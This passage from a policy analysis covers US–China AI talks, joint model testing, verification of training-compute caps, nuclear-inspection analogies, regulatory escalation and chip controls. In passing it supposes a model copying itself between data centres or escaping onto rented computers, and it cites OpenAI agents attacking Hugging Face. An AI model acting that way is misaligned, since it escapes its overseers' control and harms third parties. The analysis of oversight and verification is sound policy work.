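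The United States and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share. In mid-November the public still didn't know who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

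In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). That would be a modest start on joint testing, because officials can explain how they test without handing over a model. He added that neither side should have any illusions about their differences (etnet, *【ＡＩ】美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解*, 2026).

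Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The next day Trump announced they would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

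Bessent described a more specific result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement after the talks included this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and they would first have to settle which operations count as major (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). For now it is a shared principle that outsiders know of mainly from one side's account.

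It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) gave its date as 27 November and said He and Bessent's dialogue would continue under the trade mechanism. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December. The two governments could argue that the presidents' talk in Shenzhen met the deadline, but that talk lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran.

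The two countries' armed forces have more regular contacts. In November, defence officials spent two days in Washington on crisis communications, and another group met in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters at sea (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). But a memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because US administration officials disagree about it. The AI channel could hold regular meetings too, so that the people at each end know one another before a crisis. However, because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it.

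Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could then impose the same requirements under its own law, without letting foreign inspectors in.

### The network of testing agencies

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already does something close to joint testing, mostly among American allies. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. The ten founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

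By the end of 2025 the members had run three joint exercises:

- In the first, British, American and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to see whether separate teams could get comparable results on general knowledge, invented answers and several languages.
- The next tested two models in ten languages. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and the AI systems that graded the answers made enough mistakes that the testers still needed human reviewers.
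- The third tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The testers found that they had to read the full record of what an agent did, because a simple pass or fail could hide why it had succeeded or failed.

These findings are more about how to test models than about how dangerous a particular model is. They are still useful because two governments that disagree about a model need to know whether their scores differ because of the model or the testing method.

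The network has no authority over its members or developers, so it can't demand a model, publish a finding that a member wants to keep secret, or delay a release. The first two exercises used models with downloadable weights, which avoided the harder problem of sharing an unreleased model. The White House's reported request to withhold new models from AISI suggests that this problem exists even between close allies.

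### The United Nations, the summits and the Wuzhen proposals

The United Nations has set up two bodies that include countries outside the network. The 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise the evidence on risks and benefits each year, which is most useful to governments that can't afford a testing agency. The panel can't inspect a laboratory or tell a state what to do. Every member state can discuss the evidence at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

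The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so neither body is likely to gain powers over American developers soon.

The latest global AI summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, but the commitments are voluntary. A summit can still prompt a government to act at home. At the 2023 summit, for example, Britain announced the body that became AISI.

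The World Internet Conference report, launched at Wuzhen, proposes five joint mechanisms:

1. Coordinate safety evaluations, so that countries can compare and review one another's evidence.
2. Coordinate verification, so that others can check whether developers and governments carry out their safety commitments.
3. Report incidents and respond to them jointly, so that one platform's or country's experience helps to protect others.
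4. Improve shared arrangements for AI agents and open models, including ways to trace who is responsible for a failure.
5. Build capacity by making tests, standards and case studies available to more countries.

The first, third and fifth extend work that testing agencies already do, and China's involvement in the report makes them more interesting as a possible basis for talks with Washington. None of the five is a cap on development, and the report excludes military AI, so its proposals would not help check the understanding that Bessent described.

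### How to check a cap on training

Verification is checking, by technical or human means, that a party does what it promised. A limit on the computing used to train a model is a good test case because computing needs chips, buildings and electricity, which are easier to observe than software.

If the United States and China promised that neither would use more than 10²⁷ operations to train any one model, a secret run of that size would take about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips a full year. This assumes that each chip runs at a realistic 40% of its top speed of 990 trillion operations per second, which gives about 1.25 × 10²² operations a year. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips would draw roughly 110 megawatts. The same run would need fewer chips if they were newer models.

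#### Declare the sites

Each government would list its large data centres, along with each one's owner, power supply and chip types. The other would check the list against satellite images, electricity records and its own intelligence. A site that draws 110 megawatts needs a substation and a large cooling system, which are both hard to hide.

This depends heavily on the level of the cap. Only about 800 H100s, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building, could break a limit of 10²⁵ operations in a year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a lower cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. About 80 H100s could break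 that cap in a year, which explains why they would monitor such small clusters. Enforcing the lower cap would also require far more inspections.

#### Count the chips

Inspectors would start with manufacturers' records, which show how many chips exist, and trace the chips to the declared sites by serial number. They would need to check only a random sample. Suppose a country declares a million chips and has secretly moved 80,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 36 chips chosen at random from the list, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.92³⁶ ≈ 0.95). To detect 8,000 missing chips with the same confidence, they would have to check about 370.

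Random checks can't find chips that were never on the list. China would have to open its chipmakers' records, and both sides would have to account for chips that smugglers had already moved. Inspectors would also need a way to confirm that a chip matched its serial number and wasn't a cheaper one with a false label.

#### Check the workloads

A legal data centre could still train an illegal model, so inspectors need to know what its chips are doing. This is the hardest step, because the obvious way to find out is to read the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets.

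Yonadav Shavit proposed a way around this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, the chips would regularly record fingerprints of the model's weights, which are short codes that commit the developer to particular weights without revealing them. Later the developer would have to show how the training run produced those weights, and inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen parts on computers they trust. If the results matched, the developer could not easily have invented its account of the training run.

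To check a cap on training runs, two rival states would first need a computer they both trusted, and neither is likely to accept one that the other built alone. They would also have to define a training run, because a developer might divide the work between several sites, or use one model to generate training data for the next, and claim that each part was below the cap.

#### Resolve anomalies

Chips break and operators lose paperwork, so inspectors will find discrepancies even if nobody is cheating. An agreement should therefore set out how to resolve them. The inspected country might have a week to explain a missing chip, after which inspectors could visit the site, interview staff and examine repair records. If they were still not satisfied, a joint commission would consider the case. Without deadlines, a government could keep offering explanations until it had finished a banned training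 run.

#### What is possible today

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identify six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Several methods together would be much harder to evade than any one of them. But Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

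| Step | Possible today | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Declare sites | Lists, satellite images and electricity records | Better ways to find small sites |
| Count chips | Serial numbers, random visits and location checks on some chips | Identities that nobody can forge, on Chinese as well as American chips |
| Check workloads | Interviews, operators' logs and protection for whistleblowers | Monitoring devices and test computers that both sides trust |
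| Resolve anomalies | Site visits and a joint commission | Political agreement on deadlines and consequences |

With today's tools, the two countries could probably detect a very large undeclared data centre, but they could not be confident about what a declared one was doing. Testing a new device in a real data centre will take time, which is a reason to fund the research well before anyone wants to sign a treaty.

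### The comparison with nuclear inspection

People who propose an international AI inspectorate often have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind. The agency has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of just over €400 million a year. More than a third of that budget pays for safeguards, which are checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency applies safeguards in around 190 states and makes roughly 3,000 field visits a year.

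The International Atomic Energy Agency gets its inspection rights from agreements with each state. Under the standard agreement, a state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors count it, take samples and install seals and cameras. An additional protocol lets them visit other places, usually at 24 hours' notice, to look for undeclared activity. The agency can also ask for a special inspection if the information it normally receives is inadequate. North Korea refused such a request in 1993.

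An AI inspectorate might need fewer people, because only a few countries can train frontier models. It would still be much larger than a testing agency such as AISI, which has £66 million a year and doesn't have to inspect data centres.

The comparison fails in several ways that matter more than size:

- Nuclear material is physical and leaves traces that a laboratory can detect on a cotton swab. A trained model is a file, and someone can copy it without changing the number of chips in the building.
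- Few businesses need highly enriched uranium, but banks, hospitals and film studios all use data centres. Inspectors would have to pick out one forbidden use among many legal ones.
- The United States and China are recognised nuclear-weapon states, so the treaty doesn't require them to put their weapons programmes under IAEA safeguards. In an AI agreement, they would be the main countries under inspection.
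- If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board can refer it to the UN Security Council. Washington and Beijing can both veto action there.

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, may be a better model. The two rivals could each inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and they exchanged data on individual missiles and bombers. A joint commission handled disputes. But even this well-designed agreement depended on relations between the two governments. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

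### Whether talks give away too much

Trump, who claimed that the United States led China by at least a year, argued against sharing: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A Chinese tester who learned how American officials look for dangerous abilities might also learn what they overlook. Inspectors could steal secrets, and an attacker could learn from a detailed incident report which controls are weak.

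A rival could also use an agreement to gain time. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme while a member. If the United States respected a cap on training and China did not, the agreement would help China catch up. China, in turn, would worry that a cap both sides respected could preserve the American lead.

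Some dangers don't stay in the country that causes them. An American lead in AI doesn't prevent a Chinese model from escaping onto rented computers in Europe, or a pathogen from spreading after someone releases it. Nor does it help Beijing determine whether an attack by an American AI agent was an accident. Bessent argues that the lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. It may help to block attacks by those models, but only China can quickly shut down a system running in a Chinese data centre.

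The weight of the secrecy argument depends on what the talks cover. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues make this point in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They ask whether cooperation on a topic would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm, and conclude that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable.

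By that standard, the objection to the crisis channel is weak. A warning about an incident in progress reveals little that the victim wouldn't soon discover, and it could prevent retaliation. Exchanging incident information is riskier, but officials can reduce the risk by describing how to contain a problem without explaining how the company's controls work. In joint testing, the two sides could use public questions and open-weight models without sharing their classified tests.

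The objection is strongest against a cap on development, because a party that honours it could lose its lead to one that cheats. The risk depends on how quickly inspectors would detect the cheating. Suppose the United States is a year ahead. If inspectors would detect a breach within three months, it would still have most of its lead when it resumed training. If detection took a year, the lead could be gone, and an American president would have good reason to refuse the deal. Today's tools can't guarantee detection within three months if the cheating happens inside a declared data centre.

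## Combining diplomacy, leverage and enforcement

A government can order its own developers to hold back a dangerous model, but it needs leverage or diplomacy to influence foreign developers. These instruments can support one another, since a state that restrains its own companies has a stronger case when it asks a rival to do the same. They can also interfere with one another, as when a new chip restriction sets back negotiations or a harsh order discourages companies from showing officials their next model.

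### Two theories of combination

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) how a regulator can combine persuasion with punishment. The regulator first explains the rule and asks the company to comply. If the company refuses, the regulator sends a warning, then seeks a fine, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. It returns to milder steps once the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end near the bottom. They argued that a regulator with severe penalties in reserve rarely has to use them.

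The EU AI Act follows a similar order, from information requests to fines and withdrawal. In one day in June 2026, the US government went from phone calls to an order that took two Anthropic models offline.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that gradual escalation may not suit catastrophic risks. If a model is already copying itself between data centres, officials can't begin by asking the developer to comply. For most failures by AI developers, such as a late report or a weak safeguard, officials have time to start with milder measures.

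Coercive diplomacy uses threats to make another state stop or undo something without going to war. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat needs a matching assurance. A government that threatens to cut off chips unless a rival ends a project also has to convince the rival that the chips will keep coming if it complies.

Alexander George compared several attempts at coercive diplomacy in *Forceful Persuasion* (1991). In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy blockaded Cuba and threatened to attack the Soviet missiles there. He also promised not to invade the island if the Soviet Union removed the missiles, and privately offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet Union agreed. In 1941, by contrast, the United States cut off Japan's oil and demanded that it withdraw from China. Japan's leaders went to war rather than accept those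 terms.

### What a government must be able to do

Both theories require the other side to believe that officials have the power to take the next step and would accept the consequences. A threat to remove every model a company sells is less believable than a threat to restrict one, because removing them all would also harm the hospitals and banks that use them.

Officials must also be able to tell whether others are complying with their demands. A domestic testing agency can check whether a developer has repaired a safeguard, but verification abroad is much less developed. Officials must make their demands clear, too. Commerce gave no reason for the restrictions in its June letter to Anthropic, so the company had to find out in talks which repairs would satisfy the government.

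The government has to stop applying pressure once the other side complies. An official needs the authority to lift the restriction, and other departments must not add new demands. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, but the permanent ban on chip sales to China that Congress is considering would leave no such option.

Some simple algebra shows how these abilities depend on one another. Suppose a company expects a penalty *P* with probability *d* if it defies an order. It expects the same penalty with probability *e* even if it complies, because officials may misjudge it or keep the restriction in place anyway. If complying costs *C*, the company does better by complying only when:

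*C* < (*d* − *e*) × *P*

If the penalty is $600 million and the company has a 70% chance of being punished if it defies and a 20% chance if it complies, it will spend up to $300 million to comply. If the chance of punishment after complying rises to 60%, it will spend at most $60 million. That is less than the $85 million that the hypothetical developer in the enforcement example would gain by avoiding a month's delay. Doubling the penalty would help, but if officials punished compliant and defiant companies equally often, no penalty would be large enough to make compliance worthwhile.

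### Voluntary access and punishment

Testing agencies in the United States and Britain depend on developers for access to unreleased models. If officials use what they learn to restrict a model, other developers may give the agencies less access.

Anthropic let government testers examine Fable before its release, and the government forced the model offline days later. OpenAI then had to delay GPT-5.6 because, according to Fortune (2026), officials found it had capabilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

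Voluntary access continued anyway. OpenAI gave the government GPT-6 Astra to review, and in October Anthropic disclosed embarrassing incidents. But outsiders can't tell whether companies now give testers less time or weaker versions. Companies may also have kept cooperating because they feared an order if they stopped, which would suggest some threat of punishment helps.

A government can reduce the conflict by making concealment much more expensive than disclosure. Suppose that reporting a dangerous fault leads to restrictions that cost a developer $50 million, and officials have a 10% chance of discovering a fault the developer hides. The penalty for hiding it must exceed $500 million, because 10% of that is $50 million. The EU's maximum fine for the hypothetical developer would be just enough. A $1 million state penalty would be far too small, although a state could also make discovery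 more likely by protecting whistleblowers.

Reporting a danger should not exempt a developer from restrictions. Officials may have to withhold the model regardless of who found the fault, but they can limit the restriction to what the repair requires and reserve fines for companies that hid something.

### Secrecy and confidence

Officials have good reasons to keep a cyber benchmark secret, but a company that doesn't know the threshold can't design its model or safeguards to stay below it. A secret benchmark therefore influences companies mainly after they have built the model.

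Secrecy also affects allies, and the United States needs them to make its chip controls work. The Institute for Progress considers immersion lithography machines the most important chokepoint that the controls don't yet fully cover. These machines print the finest patterns on many advanced chips, and companies in the Netherlands and Japan make them. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have to explain to these companies why they should lose sales in China, and could do so more easily if they had seen the evidence of danger.

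The British and American testing agencies, AISI and CAISI, can share evidence when a model is public. They jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that the model helped with exploit development and offensive hacking, and that its safeguards did not prevent this. Either government could use that finding to argue for better defences or to raise the issue with the Chinese government.

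Unreleased American models are harder to share, and the White House has reportedly asked companies to withhold them from AISI until US officials have tested them. This can protect American companies' secrets, but Britain must then either trust American conclusions or wait for access.

### Speed and accuracy

The June order was a quick decision based on thin evidence. Anthropic later found that at least eight other models could produce the demonstration that had alarmed officials. The response to Megaspeed was too slow, since Commerce added the company to its blacklist about 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

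Officials can choose between speed and accuracy partly by asking which mistake they could reverse. A developer that runs a closed model on its own computers can add a safeguard or withdraw the model after release. It permanently loses those options if it releases the model's weights, as AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Officials therefore have more reason to act quickly before an open-weight release than after a closed one, provided they have the authority.

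Putting an expiry date on an order to suspend a model lets officials act on early evidence without leaving a mistake in place for months. The AI Kill Switch Act would also be better with one. Businesses that relied on the model still lose service in the meantime, so officials should take that harm into account before issuing even a temporary order.

### Chip controls as protection and as a bargaining tool

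The United States has to choose between keeping chips from China for security and offering them in return for concessions. The choice is difficult because a concession, such as a promise to test models before release, may be worth less than the computing power China would get in return.

The Institute for Progress wants tighter controls partly because it expects a longer American lead to give negotiators more leverage. This leverage works only if China expects to get something in return for making a concession.

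CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describes a Fox News interview in which President Trump suggested that China might get to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, after newer ones had overtaken them. This would protect the American lead, but if China can get the chips just by waiting, the offer won't change its conduct. To use the chips as leverage, Washington would have to attach a condition, such as safety tests of the buyers' models.

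China has leverage too. In September 2025 the United States extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A month later China announced broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. CNA reports that both governments then suspended their measures under a trade truce. The United States did trade away a control in this case, but for minerals rather than safer AI.

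### Whether chip policy and the 2026 talks were linked

After the September meeting in New York, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the US and China had excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment from their AI talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). In November, US officials again said that the controls were not up for negotiation (Los Angeles Times, *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, 2026).

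The talks, or at least the wish for good relations, still seem to have affected when the controls tightened. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for months for tougher action on chips. Multiple sources told the Los Angeles Times that Trump's courtship of Xi Jinping had slowed the process, as had advisers who were sceptical of commercial warfare against China. Asked about the split just before the Shenzhen summit, Trump said one view was that "you don't want to insult China".

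The rule on rented computing came out hours before he left for Asia. The newspaper thought it strengthened Bessent's position in the talks, and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, read it as a signal that cooperation on AI risks would not come at the expense of chip controls. But the timing may be due to a scandal at Nvidia rather than the summit. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned that weekend amid spying allegations, which China's foreign ministry called groundless, and the scandal had drawn Trump's attention to chip smuggling.

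China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump, and China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. One new restriction was therefore not enough to end the talks, though China may have held back for other reasons. Economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that reimposing controls on rare earths would destroy the trade truce (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

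U.S. officials considered how China would react when they decided whether and when to tighten chip controls, so the controls were loosely linked to diplomacy on AI safety. The evidence doesn't show that Washington offered chips in return for a safety commitment, or threatened to withhold them without one.

#### The coordination this needed

Deliberately linking chip controls to the AI talks would have required the officials responsible for each to work from the same plan. In May they apparently didn't. Bessent, who was preparing AI talks with China, told CNBC that he knew nothing about the approvals for Nvidia's H200 chips and that Commerce made such decisions, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If so, he couldn't have asked China for anything in return for the approvals.

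By November the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new chip rule, so Bessent had a say in both the controls and the talks. But the public dispute with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had favoured a less restrictive approach, may have weakened the message. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to". They could also hope that Lutnick's side would win the next argument, which would give them a reason to wait rather than concede.

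After the summit, Bessent said that officials were all committed to following Trump's instructions and that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). A written decision by the President would be clearer, and could list which controls are permanent, which ones the United States could relax in response to China's conduct, and who may offer to relax them.

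### How much lead a review would use

Opponents of domestic restraint often argue that it would let a rival catch up. The size of that risk depends on how far ahead domestic developers are and how much a review slows them down.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the strongest closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

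If a review lasts *t* months and a share *s* of normal progress continues, a country with a lead of *L* months loses this fraction of it:

*t* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *L*

The formula assumes that the foreign developer keeps its usual speed. A one-month review that stops all domestic progress would use 14% of a seven-month lead, or 25% of a four-month lead.

| Domestic progress that continues during the month | Lead lost | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 4-month lead |
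|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 14% | 25% |
| Half | 0.5 months | 7% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 0.2 months | 3% | 5% |
| All | None | 0% | 0% |

The top row is unlikely to describe a real review of one model. While testers examine the model, the developer's researchers can plan experiments and train the next one, and other domestic developers can continue their work. If the government delays only the public release, development may hardly slow, though the developer would lose some revenue and user feedback, which could slow it later.

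Repeated reviews could use up much more of the lead. Three reviews that each halted all progress for a month would use up three months, or 43–75% of the lead, unless domestic developers regained the time in between. If 80% of progress continued during the reviews, they would use up 9–15%.

The formula may also overstate the loss, because some Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. A delayed release would give them less to copy. The Institute for Progress cites an American industry estimate that preventing this copying could add about seven months to the lead. AI companies benefit from policies against distillation, so their estimate may be too high.

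#### What a shorter lead would change

If a foreign developer is six months behind domestic ones, defenders have about six months to prepare for a foreign model as capable as today's strongest, whether or not domestic developers pause. A pause affects how much stronger domestic models will be by then.

This matters if the government expects to need those stronger models for defence, but less so if the main problem is that companies haven't repaired weaknesses that existing models can already find. A month in which trusted partners use a model to repair software may improve security more than another month of lead.

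Better enforcement abroad can also reduce the share of its lead that the United States would lose through restraint at home. The Institute for Progress puts the American lead at about eight months and thinks that tighter chip controls, along with action against distillation and theft, could in the best case extend it to more than two years. A one-month stop would use about 4% of a two-year lead. But the two-year estimate is optimistic and comes from an organisation that campaigns for these measures. The institute also estimates that increasing the American advantage in computing from tenfold to more than a hundredfold would add only several months to the lead.

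#### Why the cyber estimate doesn't cover other capabilities

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. A model that is four months behind at hacking might be further behind in biology or closer in mathematics, because developers choose different training data and some skills are easier to copy.

Even within cyber, the measured lag depends on the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and wasn't the strongest model of its time. In the AISI–CAISI test, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring.

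AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses external data to estimate a gap of four to eight months between open and closed models. That gap looks similar to the cyber gap, but a general average can hide large differences between skills. Both estimates compare released models, and an American or Chinese developer may have a stronger one that it uses only internally.

### An invented case

Suppose an American developer trains a model that can take over a well-defended company network. A Chinese developer is six months behind and plans to publish its model's weights. American agencies expect to need five months to help the most important companies fix the weaknesses such a model could exploit. These numbers are invented. The Commerce Department's power to impose the restriction below could be challenged in court.

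| Time | Enforcement first | Talks first | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | NSA designates the model; CAISI repeats the test; Commerce limits access to trusted partners | NSA designates the model; the Treasury asks China to agree that both countries will hold back such models | NSA and CAISI test the model; the National Security Council settles one plan; Commerce limits access for 30 days; the Treasury informs China |
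| Months 1–2 | CISA coordinates repairs; CAISI checks the developer's new safeguards; Commerce lifts the limit | The Treasury negotiates; the developer decides when to release its model | CISA and CAISI do the same work; the Treasury asks China to test its developer's model before release |
| Months 3–5 | CISA continues repairs; the Treasury opens talks with China | Commerce limits the American model if the talks have failed | Commerce prepares a condition on chip licences in case China refuses, and promises to keep supplying the buyer if it complies |
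| Month 6 | The Chinese developer is ready to publish | The Chinese developer is ready to publish | The Chinese developer is ready to publish, unless China has agreed to hold the model back |

An enforcement-first approach protects Americans from misuse of the domestic model while companies make their repairs. Its most likely failure is that talks start too late. The real US–China dialogue shows how long even a simple arrangement can take. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that the two countries agreed on an incident channel in late September, and that when Bessent described it on 10 November, he didn't say whether it was working. Three months would probably not be enough to agree on holding back a valuable model.

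If talks come first, the American developer is likely to release its model before the negotiators finish. If it releases the model after one month, people who bypass the safeguards could use it for four months before the repairs are complete. China would also have reason to doubt the American proposal, because Washington would be asking a Chinese company to wait while the American developer did not.

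If the United States does both together, the Treasury can show China what it has required of the American developer. The assurance about chips gives the Chinese developer a reason to cooperate, if it needs the chips. The most likely failure is that parts of the American government contradict one another. Given the disputes of 2026, Commerce could plausibly approve a large chip sale to the Chinese developer before that developer has agreed to anything, or Congress could ban such sales while the Treasury is promising them.

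China's compliance would also be hard to check. CAISI can download an open-weight model and test it, but only after the developer has published it. To check a model before release, the United States would have to rely on a Chinese agency's report or agree with China on a test that both countries could observe.

A limit on one company would help its American competitors, which may be only weeks behind. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause certain research and notify the others, which would pause too. They would resume once they had adequate safeguards. This would keep the company that first reported the danger from losing ground, but competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law unless the government gives them clear permission.

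Pursuing diplomacy and enforcement together would achieve the most in this case, but only if the National Security Council can hold the departments to one plan. If it can't, the government should probably start with enforcement, which depends on fewer people and doesn't require China to respond. It should still open the channel to Beijing in the first week, even if it has nothing to negotiate yet.

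### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", and the number later passed 1,300. They asked the US government to support international work on tools that could control the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces the next models.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi strongly supports an open letter from frontier lab employees, which he reads as a request to build mechanisms for future coordination. The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. The signatories reasoned that no company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

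Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that they all move more carefully, but each gains by going faster whatever the others do, so they all go fast. An agreement can change this if companies can see that their competitors are keeping to it, which is why the signatories want technical tools as well as rules.

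The signatories know more than outsiders about what happens inside these companies. But their letter is short, and the Institute for Progress points out that it gives no specific justification for its claims that full automation is close and dangerous.

### Preparing without slowing down

The Institute for Progress found mixed evidence for those claims. Anthropic's own tests suggested its Mythos models had set a faster trend, but in August 2026 Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration. The institute still thinks the possible harm justifies preparation, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand crude measures such as a ban on new data centres.

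One proposal would define pacing as an if-then rule. Experts would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research, defence or putting existing AI to use. Overall progress might still be faster than it is today.

The institute recommends 23 measures that it considers worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless. They should:

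- target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove small;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse.

Repairing insecure software clearly meets this standard, because criminals exploit it with or without AI. Research on verification probably does too. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification for AI, so a modest programme could make a large difference. Even if no treaty follows, companies could use the verification tools to check one another's security promises.

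Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment are less clearly a low-regret option. The institute supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would extend these controls across China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such restrictions would probably be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. If China responded by ending the AI dialogue, it would close the channel that the institute wants to use for shared guidelines and verification. A longer lead might justify that loss, but any assessment of the controls should account for it.

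### The administration's case against slowing down

In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In November, he described the American laboratories as "our shield" against foreign AI and said there was "no turning back" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*, 2026). He thought the companies should keep their lead through innovation, access to the best chips and sensible policy. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

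The argument against the United States slowing down alone is sound. A stronger American model can find weaknesses in American software before a foreign model does, and an American pause would not oblige any Chinese developer to wait. The argument is weaker against a pause that both countries could verify, or against research that would make such a pause possible. It also barely covers accidents at the laboratories that are supposed to provide the defense, such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

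Bessent also told CNBC in May that he didn't think there would be AI talks with China if China were leading. If he is right, the lead gives the United States bargaining power it might not have later. Because the lead is four to eight months, that is a reason both to negotiate soon and to protect the lead.

The administration hasn't ruled out every restriction. It delayed GPT-5.6, and after the Shenzhen summit Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate AI regulation for safety, CNA reports.

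### Fear of misuse

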